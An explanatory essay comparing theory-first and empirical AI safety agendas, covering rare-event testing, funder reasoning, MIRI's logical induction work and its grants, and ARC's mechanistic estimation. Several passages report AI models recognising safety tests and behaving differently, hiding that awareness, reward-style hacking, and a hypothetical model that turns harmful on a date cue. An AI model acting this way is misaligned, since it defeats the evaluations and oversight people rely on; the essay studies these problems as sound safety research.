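# Research bets on theory-first AI safety agendas and how funders weigh them

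## What it means to bet on theory in AI safety

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. This is difficult because developers build chatbots and coding agents by training neural networks rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well, but nobody can yet tell from the weights what the network will do in new circumstances. *Our priority research areas*, a call for research proposals from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out two challenges: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

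A theory-first agenda is a research programme whose safety benefit depends on a mathematical result or framework that nobody has found yet. If nobody ever finds it, the agenda loses its main purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the research group Timaeus have all pursued such agendas, and the British funding agency ARIA built its Safeguarded AI programme around one. An empirical agenda improves safety methods by testing them on existing AI models, so it loses little if the mathematics never arrives. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, works this way. The two kinds of agenda overlap, since theorists also run experiments to check their ideas. UK AISI, whose Alignment Project funds both kinds of work, lists its research areas on a rough scale from most theoretical to most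 empirical.

### One question, approached by testing and by mathematics

Suppose a company is about to release a language model and wants to know how often it will do something catastrophic, such as helping a user make a chemical weapon.

The empirical approach starts by counting failures in tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would pass all *n* tests with probability (1 − 3/*n*)^*n*, or roughly 5%. A model that passes a thousand tests could therefore still fail three times in every thousand uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens a thousand times a day. Testers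 can also search for failures with hostile prompts, but finding one doesn't establish how often failures occur, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied the counting approach on a large scale to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour in these replies, and after release the team ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error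 for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a trick called calculator hacking, where the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Over all categories, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would persist, though they were more accurate where the rates had changed substantially.

Rarity is the main limit on testing for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its incidence was at least about 0.003%, or three cases in 100,000. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations is far below that threshold. Jones and colleagues use extrapolation to estimate rarer risks. For each test query, they estimate the chance that it draws out the bad behaviour if the model answers it many times. They then fit a line to the ten highest chances and extend it to larger numbers of queries.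 When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the rare cases continue the pattern of the less rare ones. It would not detect a model that misbehaves only in response to a cue absent from the test queries.

Someone who understands a mechanism can calculate how often it produces a rare outcome instead of waiting to observe one. The chance that ten fair dice all land on six, for example, is one-sixth to the tenth power, or about one in 60 million. Some theorists want to make this kind of calculation for neural networks. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI safety agendas, gives the goal as methods that predict properties of a network's outputs, for a given distribution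 of inputs, and that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Multiplication works for dice because each die is simple and independent of the others. The parts of a network interact, so theorists have to find another way to do the calculation. Even then, somebody must still specify which inputs the model will meet, so a successful theory would solve the problem of estimating rare outputs but leave much of the problem of predicting what users will ask.

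Other theorists would rather intervene earlier. The agenda in Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* uses mathematical ideas about learning to spot when a dangerous capability or a tendency to deceive forms during training, so that developers can step in.

Formal verification, the most demanding mathematical approach, means proving with computer-checked mathematics that a system meets a written specification. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may touch which parts of memory), proved that its code does what its specification describes and nothing more, and that the specification stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. The proof covers every sequence of operations, which no tester could try. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's conditions and limits.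 The hardware must work as modelled, and about 340 lines of low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The guarantee of secrecy doesn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. seL4's developers also warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A specification for an AI system would have to define harm and describe the world in which it might happen, which is far harder to write down than a kernel's memory permissions.

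### Why some researchers prefer theory

Tests cover only the cases that testers try, and better sampling can reduce the gaps in coverage but not eliminate them. As models have improved, concern has also grown that a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models transcripts of safety tests and ordinary use and asked which was which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. The experiment measured what models can detect when asked, not what they notice or act on unprompted. But a model's failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognized it. According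 to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, against 12.5% for its predecessor, while the rate at which it raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but concluded that it was probably expected to do the hazardous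 pour, and did it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes from such findings that once developers know that behaviour depends on whether the setting looks like a test, they must narrow the safety claims they base on tests.

Empirical researchers can partly address the concern that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real traffic. But replays depend on old logs, and a more capable model's first opportunity to do serious damage may come in a situation that no earlier model faced. Theory's strongest attraction is that a prediction computed from the weights would not require the model to act at all, so the model would have no behavior to adjust. No method for making such predictions exists yet for large models.

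### Why others doubt that theory will arrive

The history of deep learning, the method behind current AI, supports scepticism about theory-first research. Engineers built it largely by trial and error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they concede that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop and that working up to large language models will take considerable time. One problem they hope to see solved in the next decade is how to define the "features" a network learns, which are roughly the vocabulary a theory of its behaviour would use.

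Simon and colleagues base their optimism partly on theories that each explain a small part of deep learning. One such theory lets engineers tune a training setting called the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one, though nobody has a full theory of either network. This is a fair reply to the charge that theory is useless, but it is weaker evidence that theory will help prevent catastrophes. Simon and colleagues expect the coming theory to favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case, and catastrophes are worst-case events. Safety researchers could therefore still lack the bounds they need even if deep learning becomes a mature science.

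The bet also depends on when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasts differ widely, and a theory that takes thirty years to develop is of little use if the systems it was meant for arrive in five. AI might also work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that progress will more likely come from scientists working with AI, and that human overseers will want a theory they can follow unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. The second reply seems stronger, because the first is a guess about how AI will develop.

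### How a funder can justify a long shot

A research bet is a commitment of money and people to work that will probably miss its main goal but would be very valuable if it reached it. In *Hits-based giving*, an influential defence of such bets, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail". The funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), has supported AI safety since 2015. Hits-based giving means accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes, much as venture capitalists do. Karnofsky's main example was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation.

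The approach drops some ordinary safeguards. Open Philanthropy said that it would not require strong evidence before funding something, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify its decisions fully in writing. Karnofsky acknowledged a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed, and conceded in a footnote that famous successes may mislead if nobody counts the failures. His remedies were deep knowledge of the field and attention to both the best and the worst plausible outcomes. The funder's current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the tolerance for failure but is a little more cautious, adding that the organisation's estimates probably err on the optimistic side, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants.

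If evidence and consensus cannot settle a decision, a funder needs other questions to ask. DARPA, the American defence research agency, asks the eight questions in its *Heilmeier Catechism* about every proposed programme. Two of them suit theory-first agendas especially well: how long will it take, and what are the mid-term and final "exams"?

- **How long does the work need?** An agenda's time horizon is how long it needs before its results could affect how developers build powerful AI.
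- **What would count as success or failure?** A success criterion is an observable result, named in advance, that would show the agenda is working. Coefficient Giving says that it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. A stopping rule is a result or date, also named in advance, at which the researchers or the funder would give the agenda up.
- **What is left if the main goal is missed?** Fallback value is whatever the agenda still yields, such as software, trained people or partial results. DARPA's list has no question about this, though Coefficient Giving says that it looks for projects where even partial success could be highly valuable.

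A funder also has to consider counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Karnofsky gave the example of a grant that would suit another funder just as well, which he said may only move the work forward "a little more quickly".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can afford only one of two grants. The theory grant has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The empirical grant has an 80% chance of producing 5 units, so its expected value is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The theory grant has the higher expected value despite its 95% chance of failing. If a failed theory grant still produces 1 unit and a failed empirical grant produces half a unit, the expected values rise to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 for the theory grant and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1 for the empirical grant.

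| Invented case | Theory grant | Empirical grant |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback value | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Fallback value added | 5.95 | 4.10 |
| Theory grant's fallback value halved | 5.48 | 4.10 |
| Empirical grant's chance cut from 80% to 77.5% | 5.95 | 3.99 |
| Theory grant's chance cut from 5% to 2.5% | 3.48 | 4.10 |

Only the last change reverses the ranking. Raising the theory grant's chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.99 units, about 22 times as much as the same increase adds for the empirical grant. Fallback value only lowers the chance at which the two grants tie from 4% to about 3.1%. Halving the prize of 100 units would reduce the theory grant's value as much as halving its chance of success, so an error in either estimate can make it the worse bet. Funders will not learn the chance from experience soon, because telling a 3% success rate from a 5% one would take a record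 of several hundred comparable grants.

The 5% is also a product of other guesses. It might combine a 20% chance that researchers find the theory, a 50% chance that they find it in time and a 50% chance that developers then use it. If powerful AI starts to look closer and the chance of finding the theory in time drops to 25%, the 5% falls to 2.5% and the empirical grant becomes the better choice. The empirical grant is also the better choice if there is a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for the same theory work at the same time, because that cuts the theory grant's value from 5.95 to about 3.

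## MIRI: an earlier theory-first bet and how its largest funder judged it

MIRI, a non-profit long based in Berkeley, California, made an early bet on theory-first research, and the outcome is now fairly clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. In 2013 it took up a programme of mathematical research called agent foundations, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

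### What agent foundations research was for

Agent foundations research studies how a machine should reason and make decisions when it has limited computing power and must also reason about itself. MIRI's researchers thought engineers could more easily design reliable AI if they could relate their practical shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well.

The existing theories of rationality did not supply that ideal. Formal logic handles self-reference badly. By a theorem of Gödel's, a consistent and sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that relied on such a system could not fully verify its own reasoning. Probability theory has no room for uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since any statement implies a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 =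 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed it. Real reasoners are constantly unsure what a program will output or whether a conjecture holds, which researchers call logical uncertainty.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), MIRI's best-known answer to logical uncertainty, treats probabilities as market prices. On each day *n*, the reasoner posts a price for a share in every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

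Traders are computer programs that see the posted prices and buy or sell at them. Each trader must compute its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. A value or loss is possible if it results from some assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with elementary logic and with what the prover has established so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

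Suppose a share in the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 costs 10 cents, and a share in its negation costs 80 cents. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so a trader who buys one of each for 90 cents gains 10 cents without knowing anything about π. If the gap between the combined price and $1 persisted, the trader could repeat this daily, making $100 without risk in 1,000 days and an unlimited amount over time. The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited profits, so the gap must shrink towards zero. It may take a long time to do so, because the criterion allows finite profits.

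Other traders enforce statistical patterns. Suppose shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 6 cents as *n* grows. A hundred shares cost $6, and about ten of them will pay out $1 each. A trader that buys them steadily, and never holds more than one unsettled share at a time, makes unlimited profits at limited risk. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. It does so well before the prover has worked out the digits.

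A third strategy prevents overconfidence. A trader with $1 can buy one share in a statement when its price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price of a statement that nobody can disprove sank to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares that might still pay out, so the price must settle above zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market by combining the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and finding prices at which it has no profitable trade to make. They can always find such prices because every trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. This requirement also handles paradoxical statements such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and a share in it is worth $1, but at 60 cents it is false and the share is worthless.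 If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, a stable price exists, and it converges on 50 cents over time.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. One of the ten is a limited form of self-trust: the reasoner expects its later probabilities to be sound as long as it has only approximate access to them. The work was substantial mathematics, and it avoided obstacles that had made stronger proposals fail.

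Logical induction was also far from being a safety method. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm is extremely slow. Nobody can compute in general how long its prices take to approach their final values, since that would give a way to decide which statements are provable. It also cannot direct its computation towards the questions that matter for a decision.

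In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) called logical induction a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents that must reason about themselves. They hoped it would help scientists obtain statistical guarantees for AI systems that reason about programs or about their own effects on the world. Their precedent was Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run it, but its basic idea of weighing many predictors by their accuracy is now common in machine learning, which shows that an impractical ideal can lead to practical methods. But it is easier to use such an idea to improve predictions than to guarantee safety, because an engineer can check a prediction against data. For logical induction to reduce the danger from AI, somebody would have had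 to find an efficient approximation, design an AI system around it and persuade developers to build that system instead of a neural network. ARC's later work on heuristic estimators addresses related questions about neural networks.

### How the funder reviewed the research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, the hits-based funder now called Coefficient Giving, considered a large grant to MIRI. Because MIRI was outside mainstream academia and few people were clearly qualified to judge its research, Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review. It asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what one more researcher might contribute and partly because Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have collaborated on older papers.

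Christiano and three other advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided the four MIRI papers so that two of them read each one. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student with relevant expertise, but found only one outside reviewer for a paper on how a proof system can reason about itself. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

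They had to judge how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks from advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The academics' reviews informed only the second judgement. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) reproduces the review form, which started with a summary of the paper and the main questions it addressed. Dividing the work this way was sensible, since a logician can judge whether a theorem is hard without a view on whether it would make AI safer. But it left the judgement of relevance to a handful of people close to the funder.

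The reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reasoning proof systems. That paper's reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think it was crucial to solve the problems MIRI was working on. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

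MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, nevertheless called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded. If the prediction was right, the poor ratings were weak evidence against the research. But a funder that discounted every disappointing review for this reason could never count a review against a grant.

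The process also largely missed MIRI's strongest result, logical induction. It was fifth on the list, but MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and reviewed it.

### Why the first grant was small and the later ones were not

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff thought they could make a case for any figure from nothing to that amount, and they settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. The sum was close to what they expected to offer stronger academic researchers in the field, and they chose it to signal real but limited support.

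Several of the funder's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with its papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. MIRI was also unlikely to attract money from traditional sources, so a grant could have a large counterfactual impact. The funder was unsure of its own assessment, not least because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

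The funder set a loose stopping rule for the grant. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, and expected to renew only if it saw a stronger and more easily checked case for the theory's relevance, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

The renewal came after only one year and was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes this mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was regarded as outstanding in the field and cared about AI safety. The funder had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical on balance that MIRI's research was valuable, but it was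 more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

| Award | Amount | Period | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Panel of reviewers, then staff judgement |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive expert review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

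The four awards total about $14.6 million. In 2017 the funder aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that it usually preferred not to exceed half, so that the organisations it supported would stay independent. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator for the next award. In 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that the amount was based on the committee's combined judgements. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, contributed $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. Together with the money still to come from the 2019 award, that grant brought the funder's support to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of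 its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

The 2016 panel was fairly consistent in judging the technical quality of MIRI's work, but it could not settle whether the work was relevant, and the value of the grant depended mostly on that. The 2017 review that changed the funder's mind did not settle it either. How much weight a funder should give one enthusiastic reviewer also depends on how many equally qualified people read the same work and were unconvinced.

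### MIRI's own verdicts

By the time the larger grants arrived, MIRI was no longer working mainly on the research the panel had reviewed. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new directions that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. Agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that his main hope for the new work was to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. This was still a theory-first bet. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their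 main focus.

Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He argued that they stopped because alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should give up a project that was too slow to meet it for one that might. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI had spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year.

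MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, Bourgon explained that MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would arrive in time, while the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than it expected. Research continued as a lower priority. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and that it should do more empirical work.

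### What failed and what survived

MIRI did not find the foundations it was looking for and judged that it could not find them in time. Its theory of how the research would make AI safer also failed, because it required the builders of the first very powerful AI to use MIRI's foundations, and the leading developers were scaling up neural networks instead. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. That timeline was close to the scenario in which the 2016 advisers had thought the agenda least useful.

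The proofs in *Logical Induction* hold regardless of what happened to MIRI, and other theorists have built on them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which extends the market idea to statements that no one can ever prove or disprove, calls the framework "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature", though that field is small. MIRI's researchers and associates also produced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. A paper by Vanessa Kosoy on approximation algorithms, apparently descended from a draft that had very mixed reviews in 2016, was published in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020. None of this work is yet a method for making a trained network safer.

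MIRI's people and connections were useful too. Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI with current methods, and mentored newcomers to the field. MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for other safety groups, including Redwood Research. But not all of MIRI's influence counts towards the theory programme's fallback value. It drew attention to the alignment problem more than a decade before it took up agent foundations, so this benefit would exist without the bet.

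### A poor bet, or a reasonable one that lost?

The argument that the bet was poor rests on what the funder knew at the time. In 2016 its advisers doubted that MIRI's research would matter much even if it succeeded, and they thought it would matter least if deep learning progressed rapidly. The following year the funder raised its annual support to two and a half times its previous level based on one review, which dealt more with the quality of MIRI's mathematics than with how that mathematics would make AI safer. The funder made its largest award about two months after MIRI said it was disappointed with its own concrete results, and ten months before MIRI declared the main project a failure.

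There is a case that funding MIRI was a reasonable bet. There was little else to fund in 2016, when few people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI, and nobody could be confident that deep learning would lead to powerful systems so soon. The funder openly described the work as a long shot, so failure was the expected outcome. MIRI also stopped the work after about four years and explained publicly why, which is what funders hope for when a project is failing.

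The failure itself provides almost no evidence about which account is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasonable bet of this kind succeeds 5% of the time and a poor one 0.1%. The reasonable bet then fails 95% of the time and the poor one 99.9%, so a failure raises the odds that the bet was poor by a factor of only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05.

MIRI's unpublished research would be better evidence. If independent theorists read it and found a basic flaw that a competent reviewer could have spotted in 2018, the bet was poor. If they found sound ideas that needed another decade, the theory was better than its critics thought, but the funder should have questioned the schedule more closely. If they found a workable approach that MIRI had executed badly, another team might still succeed with it. The committee's estimates from 2019 and 2020 would also help, particularly the chance of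 success its members assumed and the other grants they were comparing.

On the public record, the 2016 grant looks reasonable, because it was small and the funder stated its doubts and set conditions for renewal. The 2020 grant is much harder to defend, because it was 15 times as large and outside reviewers could not examine most of the research it supported.

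## The Alignment Research Center: predicting a network's behaviour without sampling it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, works with neural networks as they are, whereas MIRI looked for foundations for building a new kind of AI. ARC wants an algorithm that can work out from a network's weights how often the network will do something catastrophic. The agenda comes largely from Paul Christiano, who helped Open Philanthropy review MIRI's papers in 2016 and returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. Like logical induction, the agenda concerns what to believe about unproved mathematical facts. For ARC, the fact is usually a number, such as the average output of a particular network.

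ARC began with a different problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, illustrates it with a model that predicts security camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict peaceful footage even though its internal calculations reflect the burglary. ARC wanted a way to extract that information from the model. The visitor had trouble turning this goal into experiments on current models. In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs.

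### Heuristic explanations

A heuristic explanation is an argument that supports an estimate without proving it. ARC bases such arguments on the presumption of independence, treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit takes three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the first and second bits are both 1 and the second and third bits are both 1. Each of these conditions holds a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The first estimate is too low because both conditions depend on the second bit. Given an explanation that includes this dependence, an estimator could correct the figure without running the circuit.

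Mathematicians reason in the same way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime. If a number being prime did not affect the chance that the number two above it is prime, about one number in 430 would start a twin pair. But every prime above 2 is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes then lowers the chance by about a third. The corrected estimate is one in 325, which agrees well with actual counts. The same argument predicts infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians generally find it convincing, although nobody has a proof.

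If there were only finitely many twin primes, the heuristic argument would be badly wrong, and ARC thinks there would have to be a reason. Its no-coincidence principle holds that whenever a mathematical object behaves in a way that a simple heuristic argument makes very unlikely, some structure in the object explains it. ARC also expects that the explanation need not be much longer than a description of the object. A trained network is such an object, because it answers questions correctly far more often than a network with random weights would. ARC therefore thinks this behaviour must have an explanation roughly the size of the network.

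David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. His most awkward example for it is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple reason why it should be. Under the principle, they must therefore think either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.

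### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC now usually uses the term "mechanistic estimates" instead of "heuristic explanations". A mechanistic estimator predicts a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

Suppose that a network takes 30 bits as input, that a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0, and that it outputs 1 on each of a hundred randomly chosen inputs. Sampling would suggest an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred known cases and keep its original guess for the other billion or so, which gives 100/2^30, or about one in ten million. This estimate looks perverse, and it is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC responds that such a regular network must have a short explanation, and that the estimator may answer 1 only once it has received that explanation. This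 strict rule is meant for networks whose good behaviour in tests does not carry over to other situations.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC staff member's personal account of the agenda, makes its best attempt at an intuition: an estimator should break a frightening object into simple pieces that cannot jointly deceive the people examining it. Examining neurons one at a time would not be enough, because any deception would lie in how they interact. ARC's main conjecture contains the word "mechanistic", so for now outsiders judging the agenda have to rely partly on ARC's researchers to say whether a method qualifies.

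### The rare-event example

*Competing with sampling* uses an idealised case to show the value of knowing a network's structure. A detector examines a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds once in a million cases. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore (10^−6)^3 = 10^−18. Running the model until one occurred would take about 10^18 runs, or more than 30 years at a billion runs a second. Somebody who knew the structure could estimate the three rates separately and multiply them, using about three million runs.

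Three million runs is a bare minimum. A million runs would produce a one-in-a-million event once on average, and about 37% of the time would not produce it at all. With 100 million runs for each condition, every rate would be accurate to within about 10%, and the total would still be far less than 10^18.

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. In a talk summarised in *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one such cue triggered all three conditions together, the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator that missed the common cause would give false reassurance. ARC therefore needs explanations that capture all the relevant structure, including any that a developer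 would not think to look for.

### The matching sampling principle

The average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the model's output divided by *N*. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least this well with the same amount of computation. More precisely, for every architecture (a network's layout without its weights), there should be an estimator that takes in the weights and an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. It should run in time at most proportional to that of *N* runs, with a squared error no greater than that of sampling.

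Stated like this, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network using one explanation that is too short to list all the answers.

ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose that a network's output depends only on the first ten bits of its input, and that by pure chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations. The estimator can use the network's structure to work out that only ten bits matter, but it has to check all 1,024 combinations to find the 49%. If it has time for only half of them, it will do slightly better than sampling at best. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even in cases like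 this will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

To be useful for predicting catastrophes, an estimator would have to do far better than sampling. If an event happens once in a billion runs, the expected squared error from a million samples is 10^−15. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of only 10^−18, so it would beat sampling but be useless as a warning. Success on ARC's average-error measure is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can predict rare disasters, unless ARC also tests it on rare events.

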